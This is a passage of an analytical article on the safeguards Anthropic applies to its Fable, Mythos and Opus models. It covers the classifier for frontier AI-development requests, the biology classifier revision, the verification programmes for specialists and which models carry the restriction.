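The model that returned on 1 July also had different safeguards. Anthropic (2026) wrote that day that it had addressed the events behind the government's directive with new safeguards. The government had approved Mythos 5 for a set of US organisations on 26 June, but Anthropic was still negotiating access for its other partners. Complaints from early June and July are hard to compare because safeguards other than the AI-development classifier also changed. A fall in complaints could mean that the classifier had improved, or that the people most likely to trigger it had moved to other models during those nineteen days and not come back.

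Anthropic was already giving much of its attention to cybersecurity before the suspension. In its post on restoring the model, it said it had moved staff from other teams in the month before launch and doubled the number of people working on safeguards against misuse. This may help explain why it had no visible classifier for AI development ready on 9 June, though Anthropic hasn't given that as the reason.

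### Vetted access for other fields

Biologists were the first to see a large improvement. Anthropic had intentionally launched Fable 5 with almost all biology questions blocked. On 7 August, the company announced a new classifier that had cut biology-related fallbacks by about 85% in its tests. To build it, Anthropic rewrote the rules for what the classifier should allow, describing harmless uses in much more detail, and asked experts inside and outside the company to comment. It then produced new training data from those rules, retrained the classifier and checked that it still generally caught harmful and dual-use requests.

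The 85% is the fall in all biology fallbacks, not a false-positive rate. But the method could probably help AI researchers too. For instance, Anthropic could write rules that explicitly allow code for studying a published model's activations or training very small models. It has not announced such a revision.

Anthropic also created ways for specialists to apply for fewer restrictions. Its Life Sciences Verification Program gives approved organisations access to its most capable models for internal research, and its Cyber Verification Program does something similar for security work. *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, published by Anthropic on 9 November 2026, describes both programs as "recently expanded" and invites organisations in both fields to apply for Mythos.

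There appears to be no comparable programme for AI researchers. Anthropic's support article for the Opus models, *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5*, covers all four categories of restricted requests and explains how to apply for an exemption in cybersecurity and biology. For frontier LLM development, it offers only the general feedback button. The Fable article mentions plans to consider wider access for cyberdefence and biology research, but not for AI research.

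Getting Mythos through one of the other programmes would probably not help either. In the audit of Fable 5.1 and its restricted counterpart, Mythos 5.1, Anthropic ran Mythos with all its safety classifiers except the cybersecurity ones. Fable's classifiers in that audit included one for AI research and development, so Mythos presumably had it too. A drug company with access to Mythos might still have its requests blocked if it tried to build a large language model.

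Two narrower routes remain. A business can ask for express approval under the commercial terms, though Anthropic has published no procedure for this and approval wouldn't necessarily turn off the classifier. The other route is automatic, and researchers can't apply for it. Anthropic says it is refining the Opus safeguards partly by "factoring in a range of account trust signals", which suggests that the same request may be treated differently depending on who sends it. It doesn't explain what the signals are or whether they affect requests about AI development.

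A plausible reason AI researchers have no programme of their own is that an open-model developer who explains a project honestly confirms that it is what Anthropic wants to restrict. A biologist can show that a project is meant to produce a vaccine, and the danger lies mainly in other people's projects. Evaluators and interpretability researchers could pass the same sort of check as biologists, so this reason doesn't apply to them.

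### Which models have the safeguard now

In June, Fable 5 was the only publicly available model with the safeguard. Anthropic has since extended it to at least two others.

| Model | Frontier-development safeguard | Where flagged requests go |
|---|---|---|
| Fable 5 | Yes | An Opus model (Opus 4.8 at launch) |
| Fable 5.1 | Yes | Opus 5 in Anthropic's audit |
| Opus 5 | No | Not applicable |
| Opus 5.5 | Yes | Opus 5 |
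| Fable 5.2 | Not established | Not established |

The extension to Opus 5.5 probably matters most, because Anthropic recommends that model for most everyday coding. Researchers who had avoided the restriction by using an Opus model may now encounter it on Opus 5.5. They can still choose Opus 5, which doesn't have the classifier and which Anthropic describes as better than Opus 4.8 "across the board". The help available after a flag has therefore improved since June, at least for users of Opus 5.5.

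Anthropic has also changed its examples of what the classifiers target. For Fable 5 and 5.1, it now lists distributed training infrastructure, machine-learning accelerator design, and kernels for "certain non-standard chips". For Opus 5.5, it lists only kernels for certain accelerators. Pretraining pipelines no longer appear in either list. The university engineer's request might now go through, but both lists give examples, not full definitions, so Anthropic may have shortened the description without narrowing the classifier. The reference to non-standard chips suggests kernels for ordinary Nvidia cards are not the main concern, though Anthropic doesn't define "non-standard". Anthropic calls the set of restricted AI tasks narrow. A few lines later, it calls its blocking safeguards in general "intentionally broad".

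It is unclear whether Fable 5.2 has the safeguard for AI development. On the product page, Anthropic mentions safeguards only for cybersecurity and biology. The support article covers only Fable 5 and 5.1, and the developer guide's list of models with classifiers omits Fable 5.2, even though the product page describes fallbacks for it. But the summary of the Fable 5.1 system card also mentions only biology and cybersecurity, and that model does have the safeguard. Anthropic also added it to Opus 5.5 and would need a reason to remove it from a more capable model, so Fable 5.2 probably has it too. The product page recommends Fable 5.2 for running machine-learning experiments and improving their results, which is compatible with the safeguard because Anthropic has always said that most machine-learning work falls outside it.
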